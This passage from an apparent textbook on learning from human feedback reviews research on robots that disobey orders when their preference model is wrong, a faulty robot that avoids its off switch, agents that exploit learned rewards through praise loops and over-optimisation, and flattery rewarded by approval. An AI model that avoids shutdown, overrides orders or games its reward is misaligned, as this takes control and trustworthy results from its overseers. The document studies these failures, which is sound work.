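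The advantage can turn into a loss if the robot's model leaves out something the owner cares about. Suppose the robot compares routes only by speed and quietness. Route A scores −1 on both, B scores 0 and C scores 1. No weights on speed and quietness can make B the single best route, because C is best if the weights sum to a positive number, A is best if the sum is negative, and all three tie if it is zero. The owner orders B because it avoids the sleeping cat. The robot cannot represent the cat, so it treats the order as a mistake and takes another route.

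In Milli and colleagues' simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient and still eventually reached the full advantage over blind obedience. A designer who is unsure which features matter to the owner should therefore include too many rather than too few.

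Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to check whether its model of the person's wishes is missing something. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it infers her wishes from that order alone and checks whether it would then have chosen the same action itself. With a correct model, it would have done so for nearly every order, so a low count suggests that the model is incomplete, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others.

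*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that the check would miss. CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games. Suppose the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It sees the owner order the good action every time, so it predicts her orders perfectly and passes the check, but from then on it performs the bad action.

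In Carey's main example, a robot's program may contain one wrong sign. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A safe action is worth 1. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. It takes the risky action whatever she orders, because both values are higher than the safe action's. The action is actually worth −50 in half of these cases, or 5 per cent of all cases, which is an average loss of 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so on average she would be better off without the robot.

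Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. The robot is uncertain about her wishes, as the theory requires, but it is certain of an incorrect formula for turning those wishes into scores. The theorem about waiting doesn't apply here because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct.

Carey then programs the robot to shut down on command, regardless of what it infers. The person can now order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will take a route on which she can't reach the switch if one is available. Rewarding shutdown heavily makes correct robots shut down too, so they accomplish nothing. Giving a robot exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on works if avoiding the switch reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding the switch increases its reward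 even slightly. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, separately verified piece of code that works even if the rest of the program is wrong, but leaves open how to build an agent with no incentive to bypass that code.

Deference can fail even if the program contains no mistake. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a result from the same year by Garber and colleagues, who found that an agent that shares the person's goals may still resist shutdown in an off-switch game where the two have different information. Suppose the robot sees a pan catch fire behind its owner and rushes past her, and she reaches for the switch because she has seen only the rush. Her press is then weak evidence about whether the robot's plan is good, so her error rate for this decision is high. Resisting would be in her interest here, but to her it would look the same as a faulty robot's resistance.

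*The Oversight Game* also describes AssistanceZero, the first scalable method for solving assistance games. It gave effective help in the building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Large numbers of goals are therefore less of an obstacle than before, but an agent can still start with wrong assumptions about how people reveal their goals.

One such account, which Milli and colleagues and Carey both use, is that the person's reward never changes. Suppose the robot believes that the owner answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, and by October it has heard 100 more answers for the sink than for the dishwasher. Each answer changes the odds by a factor of 4. When she buys a dishwasher and changes her mind, the robot needs 100 contrary answers to return to even odds. For most of that time, it is almost certain that she is making mistakes, and by the arithmetic of the mug example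 it has little reason to wait for her permission.

A designer can let the assumed goal change over time, and the robot will then catch up sooner when the person's goal changes. But the robot's own actions may help cause that change, so the designer must decide, as in Bob's case, which of the person's wishes the robot should serve.

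## Experiments with human teachers

The theory so far assumes some rule that turns what a teacher wants into the feedback she gives. Experiments can test which rule people follow. In most of them, the experimenter sets the goal, so it is clear what the agent should learn to do, and the participants decide when to praise or punish.

### Praise for a bad student

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt. The players could teach her only by dragging the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1, which went to an ordinary Q-learning algorithm with γ = 0.75. Only one player failed to teach the task.

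On average, 69.8 per cent of a player's rewards were positive. Knox and Stone report that 16 of the 18 players gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when the robot, Sophie, mostly did the wrong thing. They found the same bias in their own older data on people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car. Of those 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear even ten lines a game, but their trainers still praised them more than they punished them.

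Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations for the bias toward positive feedback. People may treat the robot as a pupil who needs encouragement, and several players said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may stop punishing the robot because punishment seems to have no effect, since a Q-learning agent often doesn't react immediately to negative feedback. If the second explanation is right, designers can reduce the bias by making the agent react visibly, for example by undoing the action the teacher just punished.

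The players also used the reward button to tell Sophie what to do next. They could attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, and 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Leaving it there achieved nothing, so the reward only makes sense as a hint to pick it up. The algorithm could not process rewards as hints and credited them to whatever had just happened. Similarly, if a household robot bumps into a chair and then turns towards a cup, an owner who presses green to mean "yes, that cup" may teach it to bump into chairs.

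People learned how the agent worked. Many stopped giving object rewards once they noticed that these had no special effect. People also gave more feedback as training went on, and by the third quarter many were giving about one reward per action. In interviews, they said they had realised that the feedback was helping. But Q-learning benefits more from early feedback than from late.

### How praise turns into loops

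The positivity bias is harmless to a myopic agent but causes trouble for one that plans ahead. Suppose a trainer presses green twice for each step toward the goal and red once for each step away from it, close to the overall ratio in Sophie's kitchen. A robot that steps forward and back earns +2 and −1 in turn, an average of 0.5 per step. With γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, as much as in the earlier example where wrong steps earned 0. So a positive circuit can arise even if the trainer punishes every wrong step. When the robot is one step from the goal, it can finish or step back for another round. To beat the loop, finishing has to be worth more than 0.8 if γ = 0.7, 4.2 if γ = 0.9 and 49 if γ = 0.99. The trainer's usual two presses are enough at γ = 0.7, but at γ = 0.99 she would have to press green about 50 times on arrival, and at γ = 1 no number of presses would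 be enough.

Knox and Stone first tested this on existing data from the mountain-car task, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Nineteen people had already taught this task to a TAMER agent, which is myopic, and their feedback provided 19 reward models. A second agent then learned from each model for 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps each, at discount factors from 0 to 1.

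At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the car never reaching the top in the last 500 attempts. The same happened with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. With every model, the agent collected more predicted praise per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so it did better on its learning objective while failing at the task. Knox and Stone watched the agents for five of the models, and each agent kept driving through roughly the same circuit.

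At γ = 1, the car did well at first, but then its performance quickly collapsed. The good period lasted longer with some models than with others. The reward model had not changed. Most likely the agent had found a loop that gave more reward than finishing. Someone who checked the car only during the good period would have thought that training was complete.

These 19 people had been teaching a myopic agent, though, and might have given different feedback to one that planned ahead. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which 42 people each trained an agent live in the 30-state maze. Each agent had a randomly chosen discount factor, and its trainer was told to teach it to find the water as fast as possible. Training stopped once the agent had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

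Success fell as the discount factor rose. Compared with γ = 0, significantly fewer agents reached the water all five times at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) and at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), while the difference at γ = 0.7 could easily have been due to chance. At each discount factor, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than those that did, which the loops can explain.

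The trainers responded to what they saw. All trainers with a myopic agent gave mostly positive feedback, but most with γ = 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative feedback. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 trainers left at least one positive circuit in the reward model, including half of those who gave mostly negative feedback.

Punishing everything the agent does works in this maze because the agent can end the punishment sooner by reaching the water sooner. Knox and Stone decided against having the algorithm make all rewards negative. The designer would have to know in advance that every way of ending the task is good, and the teacher could no longer mark some endings as failures.

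### Making the task continue

Another remedy is to let the agent keep earning praise after it reaches the goal. In the continuing version of the maze, an agent that reaches the water returns to the start and continues. With two presses for each right step, walking to the water repeatedly is worth 200 at γ = 0.99, compared with 50 for the loop. General over-praising also no longer changes which policy is best, because a bonus of b on every step adds b/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy.

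In this version, with 107 trainers, the discount factor made little difference as long as it was below 1. The agents with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, and Knox and Stone call this the first successful case of non-myopic learning from human reward.

Agents trained this way learned something about the goal as well as the route. Knox and Stone took the agents that had learned the task and started them from ten places off the usual path. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the water from all ten. When the researchers then blocked the usual path near its end, nine of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at γ = 0.7 or below. Agents with different discount factors may have explored different parts of the maze during training, which may partly explain the gap. But the result supports the idea that a far-sighted agent can work out a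 detour its teacher never showed it.

The remedy worked less well when Knox and Stone tried a more realistic planner, which mostly updates states near the agent's current position. The agent in the maze had recalculated the value of every state between moves, which an agent in a real home can't keep doing. With the same continuing task and γ = 0.99, the median time to first reach the water rose from 70 steps to 250.

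They suspect that the positivity bias is again the cause. Praise has raised the value of places the agent has visited, while places it has never seen still have a value of zero, so it keeps returning to the familiar ones. A robot praised in the living room would have little reason to try the kitchen, and the owner can't praise it for being in the kitchen until it goes there. Starting with optimistic values for unknown places would make it explore, but it would then spend a long time doing things the owner had told it not to do.

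Some agents that had completed the maze by the shortest route later went back to worse behaviour. Among those with the local planner, this happened to seven of nine in the version that ends at the goal and four of 11 in the continuing version. The samples are too small to be sure of the difference (p = 0.09), but it has a plausible explanation. Trainers probably praise an agent more after a perfect run, and extra praise along the way can change the best policy only if the task ends.

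A third version of the maze added a pit, closer to the start than the water. Punishing everything now fails, because the agent can end the task sooner by jumping into the pit. The continuing task with full planning again worked best. But when the task ended at the water or the pit, the local planner did better than the full one. Knox and Stone attribute this to a weaker planner being less likely to find the loops.

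Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning for current applications, even though it requires the trainer to micromanage the agent. Looking ahead is easier to justify for a cup-clearing robot than for most robots, because there are always more cups to clear. A robot that should come when called finishes its task when it arrives, so its designer would have to arrange for further reward after that.

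### Judging progress

TAMER avoids the loops but assumes that the teacher's opinion of an action doesn't depend on how the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog that had to walk to a yellow square without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog avoided them but took an unnecessarily long route, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route.

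The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the long way round, so all the participants were judging the same first step. They rated it on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (treats):

| How the dog had behaved before | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise, so an algorithm that treats each rating as a fixed property of the action would misinterpret their feedback.

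COACH assumes that the rating equals the advantage, and the middle row doesn't fit that either. An alright dog that takes its usual route does no better or worse than its own average, so the advantage is zero, yet these participants punished it about as much as the participants with the good dog did. They may have expected two rounds of training to produce some improvement. The punishment isn't a problem for COACH if they would have been equally harsh about every action open to the dog, because an error shared by all the actions cancels out. The study doesn't show whether they would have been, because they rated only what the dog did.

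MacGlashan and colleagues tried both algorithms on the TurtleBot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds from a noisy camera image. The trainer, one of the co-authors, used a game controller to give +1, +4 or −1. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, including following a ball and backing away from it, in under two minutes each. For one behaviour, the trainer used a technique from animal training. He or she first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave a +4 that strengthened the whole sequence. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

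With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons, and it tended to forget one lesson while learning the next. To isolate the cause, the trainer used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. It had unlearned the lesson, just as the cup robot did when it got fewer presses once its kitchen trips were routine.

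The trainer knew how both algorithms worked and set up this last case on purpose. The trials therefore show that weak praise can erase a lesson under TAMER, but not how often this would happen to ordinary owners or whether they would get such good results from COACH.

### Feedback as a message

A dog that gets a biscuit for walking towards the house can learn that doing so produces biscuits. A child might also infer that the biscuit means "you're going the right way". In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. One way to test this is to see whether teachers create positive circuits, which are loops of actions that earn a net reward each time around. Teachers should avoid these if they are trying to motivate a reward-seeker, but the circuits do no harm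 to a learner that reads feedback as a message.

In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 single moves, each by a different virtual dog, on a 3-by-3 grid. A path led up the left side and along the top to a house, and the other four squares were garden. The participants also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of reward and punishment to nothing. For example, 25 thought a dog would prefer being scolded twice and praised twice. The ratings from 36 of the 39 participants created at least one loop that, by their own answers, a dog would want to repeat.

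Overall, these participants used praise and punishment equally, with an average rating of −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. So positive circuits don't depend on a general positivity bias. Generous rewards for each correct step are enough to create them. The balance may also help explain the bias in the other studies, because these participants had to rate every possible move, whereas Sophie's teachers could let a mistake pass without feedback.

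Sixteen participants, about two fifths, followed a strategy that neither theory predicted. They rewarded the dog for being on any path square, even when it was walking the wrong way. Perhaps they meant to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest later. A learner that treated each rating as a judgment of that move would conclude that walking away from the house is correct.

People might still withdraw praise once the dog has learned. In two further experiments, the dog improved on a fixed schedule, whatever the participants did. At the end it walked a six-step loop, up the path and back through the garden. Total feedback for the loop averaged +0.67 after two perfect "days" of training. After seven, it averaged +0.19, which Ho and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero. By then, praise for each correct step on the way to the house was still about 0.43 and falling by about 0.05 a day.

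In the virtual-dog study, participants' praise for a habit shrank as the dog mastered it but did not vanish. It would have vanished if they had been reporting the advantage, and it would not have shrunk if they had simply been marking actions as right or wrong. Their estimates of the dog's ability followed its real ability very closely (an average correlation of about 0.94), although they were less good at judging how much it had improved since the day before.

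Finally, Ho and colleagues had people train learners that responded to their feedback. One kind of learner treated feedback as a message about which policy the teacher had in mind. It started with a list of every policy she might mean and raised the probability of those that fitted her feedback. The other kind treated feedback as reward to maximise. Each of the 180 participants trained one learner for ten days of up to ten steps each. Participants could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but only the first kind reliably went into the house. The reward-maximisers walked back and forth on the path because this kept earning them praise.

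Simulated teachers taught all the learners by praising only the final step and punishing walking backwards or entering the garden, so the task itself wasn't too hard. The human teachers did not widely adopt this approach. They praised the reward-maximisers for intermediate steps no less than the others, and gave slightly more praise to the ones that planned ahead and exploited the praise best. The pattern held when the learners made no random moves and when the pictures showed preschool children instead of dogs.

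This is consistent with the maze experiment, even though trainers there became much more negative towards far-sighted agents. People punish a misbehaving agent more because there is more misbehaviour to punish, but Ho and colleagues didn't find that teachers cut the praise for correct steps that was keeping the agent in the loop. Designers who want far-sighted agents probably shouldn't count on teachers to remove the loops.

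The experiments in *Punishment* suggest that this habit extends beyond dogs and robots. People expected a punishment that sent a message without harming the offender to work as well as one that did real harm.

### The same clip twice

A teacher with a consistent strategy may still apply it inconsistently. To measure this, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, held sessions of about half an hour in which they showed 90 people 100 short clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, then showed them the same 100 clips again without telling them the clips were repeated. Half of the participants rated each clip as good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10.

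| Type of rating | How often the second rating matched the first |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% |

If random slips caused all the good-or-bad disagreements, the slip rate would be about 14 per cent per rating. COACH would then still learn in the right direction on average, but at about 73 per cent of its normal speed, by the arithmetic used earlier for wrong button presses.

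But some of the disagreements were systematic. For 74 of the 90 participants, the average rating moved by more than about 5 per cent of the scale between the two halves, upwards in 48 cases and downwards in 26. After correcting for the number of tests, Yu and colleagues found a significant change in 15 of the 45 people who gave good-or-bad ratings and in 27 of the 45 who gave numbers. The clips were identical, so the robot's learning couldn't have caused these changes. The teachers' standards had shifted within half an hour, even though the task only involved pressing a button.

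A shift that applies equally to all clips' ratings would do little harm to an algorithm that compares clips, but it could mislead one that treats 5 out of 10 as the border between good and bad. Yu and colleagues' method, STEADY, learns each teacher's border from her ratings. It sorts the ratings into a high group and a low group, keeps updating the groups, and gives more weight to ratings that clearly belong to one of them. The researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's feedback. Possible returns ranged from −50 to 14, and agents trained on numerical ratings with STEADY scored 4.22 points higher on average than agents trained on good-or-bad ratings. Agents trained on the raw numbers scored slightly lower than the good-or-bad group.

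People differed greatly in how they used the scale. A typical participant who gave numbers had a significantly different pattern from 84 per cent of the others. This is encouraging for agents with a single teacher, because an agent that learns one person's habits avoids a problem that pooled feedback would create. But STEADY can't distinguish a teacher who has become stricter from a robot that has become worse. To do that, it would need some clips that stay the same.

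### Teachers who change

If people's standards shift while they watch recordings, an agent that acts on those standards might shift them further. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. Interacting with a biased AI system made people's own judgements more biased, often without their noticing. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with other people.

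Glickman and Sharot say the effect arises because AI systems tend to exaggerate the biases they pick up and because people perceive AI differently from how they perceive other people. The Debrief reports that participants were less easily influenced when the researchers told them that a person had made the AI's judgements. Accurate AI systems, however, improved people's judgements.

The first cause is easy to reproduce in the cup robot. Suppose the owner prefers the sink to the kitchen counter only 55 per cent of the time. A robot that maximises her predicted approval will use the sink every time, even though her preference is slight. If living with this raises her preference to 60 per cent, the next round of feedback will seem to confirm the robot's choice. No one can tell from her answers alone whether the robot has measured her preference more accurately or changed it.

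Other work supports parts of this loop. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* compared people's judgements with a known baseline of human bias and found that simulated AI with a similar bias amplified it. The result held in several samples of English-speaking adults, but only for stereotypes about White men and women in images. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering AI responses made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts. People also trusted and preferred the flattering AI more, so training an agent on their approval would reward flattery.

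These experiments don't establish that a person who trains her own agent will drift along with it. They measured how AI output changes people. Unlike the participants, a trainer can punish what she dislikes, but she can only correct an influence she notices.

### Six minutes in a maze

The longest training session in Knox and Stone's maze lasted 450 steps of 0.8 seconds, or six minutes. Ho and colleagues' "days" were at most ten steps long. Researchers can use sessions this short to see how people start teaching and to detect an agent that fails quickly. But the mountain-car agents fell into their loops only after hundreds or thousands of attempts, far more than anyone would watch in an online study. A six-minute session would end before such a slow failure appeared, and the agent would seem to have succeeded.

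With short sessions, researchers also can't tell whether a teacher's feedback changed because she was bored or because she deliberately changed strategy. Praise fell over Ho and colleagues' training days and feedback rose over Sophie's lessons, but either trend might reverse in the second week. Short sessions don't show what happens when a teacher believes her job is done and stops watching closely.

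Because the experimenters assigned the goal, they could score every agent against it, which is rarely possible in a home. But a participant who has been told to get a dog into a house has no reason to change her mind about whether it should go there. She doesn't live with the dog, and changes in her own life don't affect the task. Since the intended goal stays fixed, the experiments can't measure how often teachers' goals change or how well teachers communicate the change.

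Repeating clips, as Yu and colleagues did, could help fill part of this gap. A household robot could save some of the clips its owner rated in May and mix them in with the ones she rates in October. If she rated the same clip differently, that would be evidence that her standards had changed. To find out whether the robot had caused the change, a researcher would also need October ratings from similar people who saw the clips in May but had no robot at home afterward.

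## Experiments on learned reward models: over-optimisation and distributional shift

A reward model lets researchers study failures that develop too slowly to appear in a six-minute session. Once a person has judged a few minutes of behaviour, the agent can practise for millions of steps while researchers track whether it still does what she wanted.

### Comparisons during practice

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this works for neural networks on complex tasks, and later researchers trained language models with much the same recipe. Three processes run at the same time:

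1. The agent acts and adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour. A person chooses the better clip, calls the two equal or says that she can't compare them.
3. The reward model adjusts to fit all the comparisons so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

Under the plain formula, a person almost never picks the worse clip when the difference is large, so one mistake on an obvious pair can badly distort the fitted rewards. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10 per cent of the time.

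On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents that learned from 700 human comparisons of short clips nearly matched agents that received the task's true reward. Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as a computer-generated one that followed the true reward exactly. The exception was one task where human comparisons were more useful, because the instructions told people to favour a robot that stood upright, which helped it learn. In the Atari game Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

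Unlike these tasks, a backflip had no existing score, so Christiano and colleagues taught it to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using only comparisons. After 900 comparisons in under an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. That is about one answer every four seconds, which a single teacher could manage. However, the researchers gave the feedback themselves, and they knew how the system worked.

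### What happened when the feedback stopped

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the same rally going forever. An untrained player misses most balls, so the reward model probably learned a lot about losing points from the early clips and little about winning them. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* attributes such behaviour to the model overestimating reward in situations nobody has judged.

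Better early data might have prevented this. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a tougher test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents first imitated an expert's play in nine Atari games, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons spread throughout training. For each game, the researchers froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

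In none of the nine games did the new agent do significantly better than agents trained with continuing feedback, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its predicted reward rose while its actual score collapsed. The comparisons came from the first agent's behaviour during its training, and the new agent probably reached situations that the first had never been in. Under this *distributional shift*, the reward model has to score situations that its training data don't cover.

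Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the learned reward model only when feedback had stopped. When feedback continued, performance sometimes dipped while predicted reward rose, but the behaviour then ranked lower in new comparisons.

Most of those comparisons came from a program with access to the game score. When people gave them instead, the agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising, and the resulting reward models trapped agents in repetitive, pointless behaviour, much like the positive circuits in the maze. Continuing feedback from a person can therefore create new traps of this kind even as it removes existing ones.

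### A large model in place of the teacher

Measuring how performance rises and falls during training takes far more judgements than people can affordably supply. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the person with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and defined its score as the true reward. The gold model compared pairs of answers written by a language model, and smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from its choices. The researchers then optimised the language model against a smaller model's score and recorded the gold score too.

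Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by its *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the starting policy. This is the average, over the answers the trained policy gives, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. If the cup robot used to choose the kitchen half the time and now always does, its KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69, per decision. The researchers worked with the square root of the KL divergence, which they called d.

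They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. The true reward R followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

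The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope, α − β ln d − β, is zero. This happens at ln d = α/β − 1, and the true reward there is β times d. With illustrative values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = e² ≈ 7.4:

| Distance d | KL divergence (d²) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 12 | 144 | 1.24 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |
| 25 | 625 | −1.09 |

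At d = 20.1 the improvement is gone, and beyond that the agent is worse than before training. The predicted reward keeps rising throughout, so a designer who watches only that number can't tell when to stop. But the true reward is fairly flat near its peak. In this example, stopping anywhere between d = 4 and d = 12 keeps more than 80 per cent of the maximum improvement, so a rough check against fresh human judgements would be enough to choose a stopping point.

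Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distributional shift. For example, if longer answers were better in all the comparisons, the reward model may keep favouring length far beyond the point where it helps. Random error in the reward model doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the prediction equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise follow bell curves of equal width. Half of any predicted gain is then real, so the agent still improves, though by less than predicted.

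### More comparisons and larger reward models

Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. One teacher making ten comparisons a day would take 200 days to reach that number. Hopper needed only 900 comparisons, but a robot's movements are presumably easier to judge from a few features than written answers are. Above 2,000, more comparisons raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve them.

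Larger reward models also helped. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while β fell. If β falls from 0.2 to 0.15 in the example above, the peak moves from d = 7.4 to d = 20, and the true reward there doubles to 3.0. A lone teacher can get this benefit without spending more of her time.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The agent's highest true reward grew extremely slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (99.0 per cent), so the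 exact shape is uncertain, but growth in direct proportion to the number of comparisons fitted badly (57.1 per cent).

The result resembles picking the best item from a random batch. On average, the best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is about 4.9. A thousand times as many draws puts the best one only about 50% further above the mean.

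Aouad and colleagues' theory assumes that the rewards of different answers are unrelated, so judging one answer gives no information about any other. This assumption is too pessimistic for an owner whose wishes depend on a few features, such as noise and tidiness. But the reward models in the experiments could generalise from one answer to another, and progress was still slow.

The theory also gives a stopping rule in which the KL divergence a designer allows grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL. The experiments tested best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, both of which choose among answers already written. Full reinforcement learning uses much more KL for the same improvement, so a designer can't apply these numbers to it directly.

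Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with another language model, GPT-4, as the judge. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

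### Fresh feedback, penalties and ensembles

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured the effect of continued feedback. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a gold model chose the better answer to each. They trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained the agent on the reward model's predictions.

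After one round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive beyond that point, provided each round restarted from the original policy. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

This is less than a simple calculation by Gao and colleagues suggests. If α and β stay the same in every round, four rounds of d = 5 in the earlier example gain about 1.4 each, or 5.6 in total, while a single round of d = 20 gains nothing. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, later rounds gained less than earlier ones, but the experiment doesn't test the formula directly because the most successful agents went back to the start each time.

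Agents that continued from their latest policy, instead of going back to an earlier one, over-optimised again in the second round, and their average score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Their behaviour had become so uniform that they explored little. A household robot that keeps learning from its latest policy resembles these agents more than the successful ones. If its owner waits until it misbehaves to give more feedback, she may be too late. However, the language model in this experiment had only 410 million parameters, and a larger one might recover better.

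A *KL penalty* lowers the agent's reward as its policy moves away from the starting policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. The agent settled sooner, but its true reward at any given distance from the starting policy was no higher. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the penalty with an *ensemble* of five reward models. The models learned from the same comparisons but started from different random settings, so they tend to disagree about unfamiliar answers. The agent maximised either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus an amount that grew with their disagreement.

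With best-of-n, these cautious ensembles showed no over-optimisation. The final true reward was about 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model, and about 75 per cent higher when a quarter of the comparisons had the wrong label. With reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the agent significantly worse at its task.

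The wrong labels in Coste and colleagues' test were random, but one person's errors can be consistent. If an owner always approves when the robot hides cups behind the sofa, all five models will learn to score hiding cups highly. The ensemble offers no protection in this case because it only guards against errors on which the models' scores differ.

### When the teacher's wants change

In all these experiments, the teacher's goals stayed the same while the agent moved into situations she had never judged. A person's goals can also change in situations they have already judged, as when the owner buys a dishwasher and now wants the cups put in it.

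Liang and colleagues tested this with simulated users, each played by a language model. Forty users gave household tasks and 20 gave shopping tasks. The agents first learned each user's preferences and took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again and gave them a second test. Instead of retraining a policy, the agents stored what they learned as written notes. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that they got right:

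| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps no notes | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Accepts corrections after acting | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Does both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse after the change than the agent with no notes. It asked only when it was unsure, and its old notes left it confident, so it rarely asked. Accepting corrections solved this problem. Once an agent accepted corrections, asking questions as well added little to its test results but prevented many mistakes early on with a new user.

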